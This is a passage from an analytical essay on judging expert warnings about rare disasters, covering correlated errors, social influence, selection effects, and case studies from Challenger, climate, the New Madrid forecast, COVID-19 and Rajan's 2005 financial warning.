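|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between speakers' errors is ρ, the group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, however many people speak. At a correlation of 0.5, going from twenty speakers to a hundred adds less than a tenth of one independent opinion. Adding a single equally good outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a whole one. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred speakers are worth only about nine independent experts.

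The formula concerns errors, not opinions, so experts who agree because they are all right are not making correlated mistakes. Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are about a catastrophe that has never happened, because that would require knowing the right answer. A listener can only guess from what the speakers have in common. The correlation is probably high among people who have worked at the same company and read the same internal results.

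### Seeing other people's estimates

Experts rarely form their estimates alone, so it matters whether hearing a colleague's number makes the next estimate more accurate or only more similar. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* with 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and no information about the others' answers for the remaining two. They earned money for each sufficiently accurate estimate, but not for agreeing.

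When students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer tended to end up near the edge of the group's range rather than the middle, so anyone consulting the group would have been more likely to look for it in the wrong place.

Yet the individual students' estimates were probably getting more accurate. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. If the true number is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120, their average is 90. After comparing notes they might guess 80 and 100, which still average 90. Their average squared error has fallen from 1,000 to 200 and their variance from 900 to 100, but the squared error of the average is 100 both times. In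 the experiment, the variance fell sharply while the error of the average barely changed, so the students' estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average.

This helps explain why Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 factual questions, then let groups of eight to ten see one another's estimates and discuss their reasons online for 90 seconds. Afterwards, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any. But these scores measure individuals' errors, which can shrink even if the crowd's average does not change.

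This design can't establish that the discussion of reasons made the difference, because the groups also saw one another's numbers. Gürçay and colleagues cite a more relevant 1974 experiment by Best, in which groups that received both statistics and reasons gave more accurate estimates than groups that received only statistics.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether social influence helps a crowd depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed. If one famous researcher has most of the influence, for instance, the group is likely to inherit more of his error.

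Someone who can consult only one expert should therefore usually choose one who has talked to her colleagues. If it is possible to consult all the experts, it is better to try to get their estimates before they talk, since these will also show how much they disagreed. If they have already talked, the people who changed their minds least may deserve more attention. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes using differences in how strongly people resist influence to improve a group's estimate. But an expert who doesn't change her mind may have better information or may just be stubborn.

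### Who chooses to speak

Even if every speaker is sincere and forms her estimate independently, the speakers may not be typical of their field. When those who speak differ systematically from those who don't, the resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 700 put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 200 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 50%. The mean estimate is 7.7%. More alarmed experts are more willing to speak, so 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 20% of the third publish their estimates. In another field with the same opinions, expressing alarm is embarrassing, so the shares who publish are 10%, 5% and 1%.

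| Private estimate | Experts | Speakers where the alarmed speak most | Speakers where the calm speak most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 70 |
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| **Mean estimate** | **7.7%** | **29.9%** | **2.7%** |

The published mean is eleven times as high in one field as in the other, although the experts in both hold the same beliefs and none has misstated an estimate. Using the median, which often limits the influence of extreme answers, makes the first case worse. The median of all 1,000 experts is 1%, but the median of the 37 who speak is 50%.

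In a larger field of 10,000 experts with the same habits, 370 would speak and their mean would still be 29.9%. The public would probably find 370 statements much more persuasive than 37, but would have no better reason to be persuaded.

When speakers have more to lose, this distortion can get worse even as each statement becomes more credible. If people in the first field had so much to lose that only those with an estimate of 50% thought speaking worthwhile, listeners could be very confident that every speaker meant what she said. But they would hear only that estimate, which a tenth of the field holds. The mildly worried colleagues would be just as sincere, but not worried enough to speak.

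A listener who knew how likely each group was to speak could undo the distortion. In the first field, each speaker who estimates 1% represents 100 experts, each who estimates 10% represents 20, and each who estimates 50% represents 5. Weighting the 37 statements accordingly brings the mean back to 7.7%. But the public statements don't include those weights, so someone would have to ask the experts who stayed silent. Without any assumption about the other 963 experts, the 37 estimates show only that the field's mean lies between 1.1% and 97.4%.

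## Cases from science and engineering

The lone dissenters people remember were mostly right. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes two from the nineteenth century. John Snow argued that cholera spread through London's water, and the Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Ignaz Semmelweis showed in Vienna that handwashing greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever, and his hospital dismissed him. Both men died before the medical establishment accepted their conclusions. Many other doctors must have defended equally unpopular ideas that were false, but hardly anyone remembers them.

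Historians are more likely to write about dissenters who were right than about those who were wrong, and this distorts the lessons people draw from history. Suppose 100 experts each give a warning that contradicts the consensus of their field, and 10 of them are right. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the 90 who were wrong, two-thirds of the dissenters they cover will have been right, compared with a tenth of all dissenters.

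A correct warning can also go unconfirmed because people acted on it. If managers postpone a launch because an engineer objects, nobody finds out whether the rocket would have exploded, and her colleagues may remember only that she delayed them by a day.

The five cases below include a forecast that failed and a dispute that is still open. We cannot tell from five cases how often dissenters are right, but we can compare what the first speakers claimed, what they lost and who joined them.

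### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

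The difference between managers and engineers doesn't fully explain why the estimates varied so much, because engineers also disagreed with each other. For the space shuttle's main engines alone, NASA's managers claimed a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

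Feynman got some of these numbers by holding a secret ballot. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), he describes asking three engineers at Marshall and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third was 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

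The managers may well have been sincere. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything", and a manager who believes that may have no private estimate to hide.

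NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Few disputes about rare disasters end this clearly, and this one ended only after 30 years of flights and 14 deaths.

Even the engineers may have been too hopeful about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, reconstructed how the risk had changed. Its main conclusion, according to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE, was that the shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981. The study put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 9. John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, said there had been "no way to know at the time". Feynman would probably have disagreed, because he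 had argued that a high risk would show up in near failures and that NASA had seen several.

Managers had instead taken comfort from the 24 safe missions before Challenger, but that record was very weak evidence. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3.

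The near failures were more informative. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the rings should not have eroded at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood what was happening.

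Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned about the boosters' rubber rings in a memo six months before the Challenger accident. He predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company did not fix them (Michigan Public, *40 years after Challenger*, 2026). Cold stiffened the rings, and the forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier one. The night before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues persuaded Thiokol's executives to recommend a delay.

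NASA officials on the conference call said the engineers could not prove that the rings would fail. Gas had also once got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), which was awkward for the engineers' case. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. Thiokol's executives put the call on hold. One of them told the head of engineering to "put on your management hat", and they reversed their recommendation.

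The engineers had all objected in front of one another, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain this failure. But when the call resumed, none of them told NASA that they still disagreed. Brian Russell, who was in the room, says he still regrets not speaking up. The four most senior officials responsible for the launch later testified that they had not known about the engineers' objections.

Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, was the first to tell the commission that Thiokol had recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). He spoke up from the back of the room at a closed hearing on 10 February, after a NASA official said everyone had concluded that the temperature was not a problem. Boisjoly testified four days later. On 19 February, he and another engineer, Bob Ebeling, separately gave reporters matching accounts of the call, on condition of anonymity because Thiokol had ordered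 them not to talk.

Others followed McDonald within ten days, but his example does not fully explain why they spoke. Seven people had died, a commission was asking questions, and the engineers were repeating objections they had made before the launch. Each of these circumstances would have made them more willing to speak.

After Boisjoly testified, colleagues and managers shunned him and the company took him off space projects, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*. He also had headaches, double vision and depression, according to Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, though the American Association for the Advancement of Science eventually gave him a prize. He said NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry. He spent the next 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer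 on ethics.

Accounts of McDonald's fate conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) states that speaking out destroyed McDonald's career. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol demoted him but relented when members of Congress vowed that it would never get another NASA contract if it punished him or the other engineers. He then led the successful redesign of the joints, which he called "the best therapy in the world" in 2016. Michigan Public's account is probably the better one because it is more detailed and draws on an interview with McDonald. The threat from Congress also covered Boisjoly, but his colleagues still would not talk to him.

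Boisjoly is famous because the shuttle exploded. If the cold had raised the risk of disaster to 1 in 5, four out of five such launches would have ended safely. After a safe launch, Thiokol's managers would have remembered him as the man who nearly cost them $10 million for nothing.

### Hansen's 99%

Unlike the engineers' dispute with NASA, James Hansen's dispute with other climate scientists was mostly about how confidently he could state something many of them also thought likely. He testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, when the temperature in Washington passed 100°F (38°C), as he recalls in Hansen (2021), *1988*. He told the senators he was 99% confident that the world was getting warmer and that the warming was not a chance fluctuation.

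The world was about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980, three times the typical fluctuation from year to year. Hansen put the chance of such a large departure at about 1%, and so claimed 99% confidence in a warming trend. Strictly speaking, the 1% was the chance of seeing that much warmth if the climate were only fluctuating, which differs from the chance that it was only fluctuating. His estimate also relied on 30 years of measurements to show how much the climate varies by itself, and the climate may vary more over a century than those measurements show.

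Hansen said he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", but he did not put a number on that confidence. The next day, the New York Times reported that he was 99% certain of the cause as well as of the warming itself. People also came to believe that he had blamed greenhouse gases for that summer's drought. In May 1989, a witness defended him before a House subcommittee, in testimony published by the National Academies Press, explaining that Hansen had said only that such droughts would probably become more common.

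Richard Kerr's report on how other climate scientists reacted to Hansen appeared in *Science* on 2 June 1989. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022) calls it a good article let down by its title, which set Hansen against "the World". Kerr found that Hansen's colleagues were bothered less by the direction of his claim than by the missing caveats. Some of their disagreement was about substance, however. The climate modeller Michael Schlesinger told Kerr that confidence in having detected the greenhouse effect was near zero. Someone could agree with that and still think the effect was probably there, as most of the scientists at the conference Kerr covered reportedly did, because finding it in the temperature record was a stricter test.

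Hansen faced mainly irritation from his colleagues, along with some pressure from his employer, the federal government. Before he testified again in May 1989, the White House budget office rewrote part of his text. According to Hansen (2024), it replaced a passage about measures that would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and make economic sense in any case. He told the senators that his opinions were "our scientific conclusions, not necessarily NASA policy", according to the transcript in Hansen (1989), *Climate Surprises*. He nevertheless kept running his NASA institute until 2013.

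Hansen's testimony got enormous publicity, but it did not lead many others in his field to quickly make similar statements. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. In 1995, about seven years after Hansen testified, it supported his general conclusion, saying that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2021 it called that influence unequivocal.

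Hansen was right that his colleagues were too cautious, but his estimate of the rate of warming was too high. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared old climate projections with later temperatures and found that Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 had overestimated the warming by about half. This was largely because methane and some industrial gases increased less than he had assumed.

### The earthquake that did not come

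Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, said there was a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid zone, in the middle Mississippi valley, between 1 and 5 December 1990. The fullest account is a US Geological Survey report by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993), *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. Two of its four authors had publicly or privately opposed the forecast, so these two are well informed but not neutral.

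The zone is dangerous in the long run. Three earthquakes of about magnitude 8 hit it in the winter of 1811–12, and seismologists in 1990 thought there was about a 50% chance of one of magnitude 6 or more in the next 15 to 30 years. If that risk was spread evenly over time, the chance in any five days was between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,200. Browning claimed a risk roughly 800 to 1,600 times as high.

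He reasoned that an unusually strong tidal pull on the Earth's crust would set off faults that were already under stress. But the pull he expected was only 0.6% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had occurred on either date. The most careful studies had found no meaningful link between tides and earthquakes.

Most people who believed Browning were relying on his record. A Memphis newspaper introduced him in November 1989 as "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake", according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*. A tape of the speech in which he had supposedly done so showed him saying that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world at about that time, and perhaps a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes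 of that size happen every year, or two a week. Browning's admirers praised his successes and discounted his failures, so his record was biased in the same way as the history books.

In June 1990 the forecast gained its one credentialed supporter, David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. He wrote a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record, and compared him to a batter who had "hit several home runs". Stewart insisted he was asking only for the method to be properly considered. But reporters now had an independent expert to quote, and could present the forecast as one side of a scientific debate. In July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch ran the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously".

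Almost every other seismologist thought the forecast was worthless, and some said so early. Robert Herrmann of St. Louis University called it "alarmist and irresponsible" in January. Many others did not want to dignify it with a reply and hoped it would "blow away". Spence and colleagues suggest that collegiality and respect for academic freedom may also have made scientists reluctant to attack Stewart. The national council that evaluates earthquake predictions initially declined to examine this one, considering it scientifically insignificant.

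The council published a point-by-point rebuttal on 18 October, nearly eleven months after the first press reports and less than seven weeks before the predicted date. Three days later, two newspapers revealed that Stewart had worked with a psychic in the 1970s to predict an earthquake in North Carolina, which did not happen either. By then many people had decided to prepare for December just in case. A small earthquake in September, fairly routine in size for the region, had frightened them further.

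The public response looked a lot like an information cascade. Many schools announced closures, some because they expected high absenteeism and would lose state funding for every missing pupil. Parents saw the closures as confirmation of the forecast, although the schools had no evidence about earthquakes. Safety leaflets from emergency agencies had the same effect, since they did not mention the seismologists' verdict. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance.

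On 3 December, more than 30 television and radio satellite trucks waited in the small town of New Madrid, but there was no earthquake. One failure is weak evidence against a 50% forecast. Someone who had given Browning's method an even chance of being sound, and who was sure there would be no earthquake if it was unsound, should have lowered that chance to 33%.

But Browning had also given odds of about 50% each to major earthquakes in Tokyo and near San Francisco on the same date, and Stewart's memo put the chance of at least one of the three at 87%. Since none of the three occurred, the chance that the method was sound falls to about 11%. The memo also described Browning as virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30° and 60° north. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater occurred anywhere on Earth from 25 November to 10 December.

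Browning risked very little by speaking. Seismologists' opinions of him did not affect his income from lectures and a business newsletter, and he kept working until shortly before his death in July 1991. Stewart resigned as director of his centre after the forecast failed, but kept his teaching post. Both men were probably sincere, and they seemed so to their audiences.

The case is a weak test of how warnings spread among experts, because Browning was an outsider and only one person with relevant credentials took his side. It is better evidence about experts' silence, because the seismologists who kept quiet thought the risk was tiny, but the public could not distinguish their silence from uncertainty. Spence and colleagues had the impression that people were calmer around Memphis, where the university had repeatedly rebutted the forecast. They call this impression subjective, and one of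 them ran the centre that did much of the rebutting.

### COVID-19 and the air

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* describes how the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called the new coronavirus airborne at a press conference in February 2020 and then corrected himself. The WHO believed that the virus spread mainly in large droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and on contaminated surfaces. On 28 March it said on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" and treated the contrary claim as misinformation.

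Several scientists were already saying that people could catch the virus from much smaller particles floating in the air. In July, 239 scientists backed *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), an appeal organised by Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher at Queensland University of Technology. The abstract gives no probability, but it uses the phrase "beyond any reasonable doubt" for the claim that infected people release viruses in droplets small enough to stay aloft and put others at risk more than a metre or two away. The evidence was much thinner on the separate question of how many infections happened this way.

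The word "airborne" added to the confusion. The epidemiologist William Hanage said that some people took it to mean droplets that drift down streets and through letter boxes and infect someone hours later. In comments reported in Harvard Chan School's *Scientists warn about airborne coronavirus infection*, he explained that the virus seemed to be most infectious during prolonged contact at close range, especially indoors. Experts who agreed about how the virus behaved could therefore still disagree about whether to call it airborne.

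The scientists signed as a group, which probably reduced the risk to each of them. The WHO had in effect accused people who held this view of spreading misinformation, and that could damage a scientist's standing. But few of the signatories depended on the WHO for their careers, and none seems to have been treated nearly as badly as Boisjoly was.

The 239 signatories were also more varied than most groups of experts who speak together. QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020) reports that they came from 32 countries and worked in fields including virology, aerosol physics, medicine and building engineering. Their errors were therefore probably less correlated, though their signatures on one text are weaker evidence than 239 separate studies would be.

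Morawska's first request was easy to meet. She told The BMJ that opening windows was "the first thing to do", though hospitals that recirculated their air might need special filters. Listeners could reasonably have acted on such advice even if they thought she was probably wrong. Delaying a shuttle launch or closing schools would have been much harder to justify given the same doubts.

The WHO nevertheless changed its guidance slowly. It first conceded that airborne transmission was possible but unlikely. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation, which helps only if the virus is in the air, and in December it recommended wider mask use. In April 2021 it acknowledged that aerosols (the floating particles) were important, but still avoided the word "airborne". It used that word clearly on a page of its website in December 2021, about 17 months after the appeal.

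Jimenez and colleagues attribute the delay partly to a century-old belief in droplets and partly to institutions defending their own position. Morawska co-wrote the paper, so this account comes from the side that prevailed. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* also supports the airborne view, but warns against dismissing its opponents as "ideologically motivated cranks". It attributes most of their resistance to sincere beliefs about what counts as good evidence.

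The history in Jimenez and colleagues' paper also includes dissenters who were right and one whose success misled later experts. For most of history, doctors blamed diseases on bad air, and Snow and Semmelweis were right to disagree. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an American public health official, challenged what was left of that belief by arguing that diseases hardly ever spread through the air, and he won. According to Jimenez and colleagues, his success went too far and gave later experts the mistaken belief that the 239 scientists had to overturn.

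### Where the virus came from

Another letter from scientists, published in *Science* in May 2021, addressed the origin of COVID-19. Its 18 signatories argued that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations, but did not say which was more likely. Earlier that year, a joint team from the WHO and China had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" in a 313-page report that devoted 4 pages to the possibility.

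Two of the letter's signers had already said much the same. Alina Chan, then a junior researcher at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, argued in a preprint in May 2020 that scientists should consider a laboratory origin. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, called for an investigation of both explanations that November. Chan told NBC News in 2021 that scientists had been afraid of being associated with Donald Trump, who had promoted the laboratory theory, and of becoming a tool for racists. In that climate, a mild statement about uncertainty could harm a scientist nearly as much as a confident accusation.

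Unusually, emails and chat messages released between 2021 and 2023 show some of the private estimates that a different group of scientists made at the start of this dispute. On 31 January 2020 Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, wrote to the US official Anthony Fauci that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered. On 4 February Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, put his own estimate at 50:50 and that of the virologist Edward Holmes at 60:40 in favour of a laboratory origin. Six weeks later Andersen, Holmes and three colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

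This may have been an ordinary change of mind. Andersen told Congress in 2023 that new evidence had persuaded him, including coronaviruses from pangolins that shared one of the features he had found suspicious. Other messages fit that explanation less well. Andrew Rambaut, a co-author, had warned in early February of the uproar that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. In April, a month after the paper came out, Andersen told his co-authors that he still could not fully rule out that laboratory culture had been involved. The messages show that the authors were aware of the political consequences and that at least one of them had more doubts than the paper expressed, but they don't show how much the political concern accounts for that difference.

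The letter quickly made the question respectable. On 26 May, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, President Biden publicly ordered US intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days. Press reports that month about illness among staff at a Wuhan laboratory also contributed, and Biden had already asked the agencies for one assessment.

One signatory, the biologist Michael Worobey, later concluded that the pandemic had begun at a Wuhan market that sold live animals. In 2022 he and his colleagues published an analysis showing that early cases clustered around the market. He had signed the letter to call for an investigation, so anyone who counted its 18 signatures as votes for a laboratory origin had misread his position.

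The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists and other experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%, though about one in five thought some other origin was at least as likely. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, but US agencies have disagreed with one another. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group reported that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had requested.

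### The five cases compared

| Case | Claim | First to speak | Cost | Who followed, and when | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Risk of loss about 1 in 100 per flight (engineers) or 1 in 100,000 (managers) | Boisjoly inside Thiokol, 1985; McDonald to the commission, 1986 | Boisjoly lost his space work and his health; McDonald was demoted, then promoted | Other engineers, within ten days of McDonald | 2 losses in 135 flights |
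| Climate | 99% confidence in a real warming trend | Hansen, 1988 | Colleagues' irritation; official edits to his testimony | The climate panel, after about seven years | Right on direction; his middle projection was too high |
| New Madrid | 50% chance of a major earthquake in five days | Browning, 1988–89 | Little for Browning; Stewart resigned a post | One geophysicist in 1990, then schools and the public | No earthquake |
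| Airborne COVID-19 | Small floating droplets pose a risk, "beyond any reasonable doubt" | Several scientists, early 2020; 239 together that July | Apparently small | The WHO, in steps over 17 months | Widely accepted |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Laboratory and natural origins both viable | Chan, May 2020; 18 scientists in May 2021 | Fear of political association | A US intelligence review, within two weeks of the letter | Unresolved |

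## Cases from finance

Financial warnings are often easier to check than warnings about rockets or the climate. It is clear whether a bank has cut its dividend, and its share price shows within minutes how investors react to a warning. But worried investors can also sell their shares or bet on a fall instead of speaking, and they make more money if everyone else stays calm while they do it. Worry can therefore spread among investors without any public statement.

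### A warning at a farewell party

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. One speaker was Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for signs of trouble. In his paper for the meeting, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) acknowledged that new financial products had made the world much better off, but argued that they had also changed what money managers stood to gain and lose.

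Bankers in the 1950s earned fairly fixed salaries and risked a run by depositors if they did anything foolish. Modern fund managers earn more when they outperform their competitors, partly because high returns attract new investors. Poor returns drive away fewer investors than good returns attract. Managers therefore have more to gain from a risk that succeeds than to lose from one that fails, especially if investors can't see the risk.

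The easiest risks to hide are tail risks, which bring in a steady income and very occasionally cause a huge loss. Suppose a manager sells insurance against a disaster that has a 4% chance of happening each year. He collects $3 million a year and must pay out $100 million if the disaster happens, so on average he loses $1 million a year. But he has an 82% chance of getting through five years without a disaster. If he does, he will have made $15 million, and a bonus of a fifth of the profits would give him $3 million that he never has to return.

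His investors can learn very little from those five years. If they initially thought he was equally likely to be selling disaster insurance or to have found a safe way to make the same money, they should now be only 55% confident that he has found the safe way.

Rajan cited hedge funds that followed one supposedly low-risk bond strategy. Their worst average monthly loss between 1990 and 1997 was 2.58%, but after Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, they lost 6.45% in September and 6.09% in October. He also pointed out that insurance companies and pension funds were selling guarantees against companies' defaults, and asked whether they could pay if many companies defaulted at once.

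The managers' other bad incentive was to herd, for much the same reason as in Scharfstein and Stein's model. A manager who buys what everyone else buys won't do worse than everyone else. Herding pushes prices away from what assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely, and sellers of disaster insurance lose money in a sudden fall. Low interest rates make all this worse, because managers have to take more risk to earn the returns they have promised. Banks had rescued markets in earlier crises by lending when others wouldn't, but Rajan doubted that they could always do so, since they now relied on those markets themselves. He concluded that there might be "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

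### How the room replied

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the official reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He agreed that individual investors might be taking more risk but denied that this made the whole system more dangerous. He argued that when more people share a loss, each can bear it more easily. He noted that output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and that banks had kept lending through the stock market's fall in 2001. He added that Japan, which had kept the old bank-based system, had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial economy in the previous fifteen years.

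Some of this was good evidence, but not all of it counted against Rajan. Kohn cited options prices, which showed that investors expected calm markets. Rajan would also have expected low options prices, since people who are eager to sell disaster insurance sell it cheaply. Twenty fairly stable years were also weak evidence about the risk of a rare crisis, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the next would be safe.

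Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was blunter, calling the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided", according to the official record in Kansas City Fed (2005). He compared finance to transport, where people had gone from walking to depending on vehicles that others owned and ran. This had made them more vulnerable to a breakdown, but few would want to go back.

Rajan later said he had felt like an early Christian among half-starved lions, as quoted in Outlook India's *A Pre-Fab Earthquake*. At a later symposium in the same series, Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank, recalled that Rajan had answered his own question with "yes" and all the critics had said "no". Liikanen added that he therefore didn't dare to criticise Rajan's new paper (Kansas City Fed, 2008).

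Rajan had allies from the first day. The other discussant, Hyun Song Shin of the London School of Economics, was sympathetic, and the Princeton economist Alan Blinder defended him. According to the organisers' summary, Kahn (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier. In Asch's experiments, having an ally was enough for most people to stop conforming to the majority, but central bankers did not come to agree with Rajan in large numbers.

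One reason is probably that few of them privately agreed with Rajan. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), he said that he had seen nothing the others hadn't, and that they were confident somebody would take care of the problem. If so, few people in the room had private doubts that his example could have encouraged them to voice.

Rajan gave two more reasons in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009). The meeting was close to a farewell tribute, and some people felt he was spoiling it. More importantly, they believed that banks had good reasons not to ruin themselves, and that the Federal Reserve could repair the damage if they did. It had already dealt with downturns in 1998 and 2001 by cutting interest rates.

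He recalled that during a coffee break after his talk, two powerful US central bankers were unhappy that he had raised the issue. Two people from private firms told them, "You guys have to stop us", and the central bankers replied that the firms could take care of it. If his memory is accurate, some people at private firms did have hidden worries. But they wanted the central banks to act, and central bankers who thought the firms already had the problem under control had little reason to treat a warning as a call to act.

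Less senior staff may have hidden more worry. In late 2006 or early 2007, Rajan asked a conference of risk managers whether they were concerned, and nobody responded. During the break, one of them told him that he was asking the wrong people, because their firms had already fired anyone who was worried. This is one man's remark, recalled 14 years later, but it describes an extreme selection effect. If firms dismiss worried staff, a survey of those who remain will find very little worry, even if it is anonymous and everyone answers honestly.

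Rajan's recollections are not always exact. In 2020 he summarised Kohn's reply as a promise to "pick up the pieces" after a collapse. In the milder published text, Kohn said that monetary policy might cushion the new kind of crisis more readily and warned that people might overestimate what central banks could do.

### How right was Rajan?

The crisis began in 2007, two years after the speech, and people soon described Rajan as the man who had predicted it. But he had given no probability or date, so it is hard to say how strongly the crisis supported his view. Suppose he had meant that the chance of a major crisis had risen from 1% to 3% a year. The chance of one starting within three years would then have been 8.7% if he was right and 3% if he was wrong. Someone who had thought Rajan and his critics equally likely to be right should have become only about 75% confident in Rajan.

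Rajan's account of how a crisis would happen is better evidence. He had warned about insurers that sold guarantees against default, and in 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that sold them on a vast scale. He had also doubted that banks could supply cash in an emergency, and many couldn't. A pessimist would have been unlikely to get both details right by luck. But Rajan told the Minneapolis Fed that he had never imagined a crisis as bad as the one that came.

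The warning did little harm to Raghuram Rajan's career. He remained at the IMF until 2006, returned to his chair at the University of Chicago, and later ran India's central bank. As a senior economist with a professorship to return to, he could withstand a hostile reception at Jackson Hole more easily than most of his staff could have.

### The IMF ignores its own economist

Rajan, one of the best-known doubters, held the IMF's most senior research post, chief economist. He began his Jackson Hole remarks by saying that his views were personal, according to the text on the Fund's website, and the Fund's own publications differed from them. In April 2006, while he was still in that post, the Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* stated that banks had helped make the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk on to other investors.

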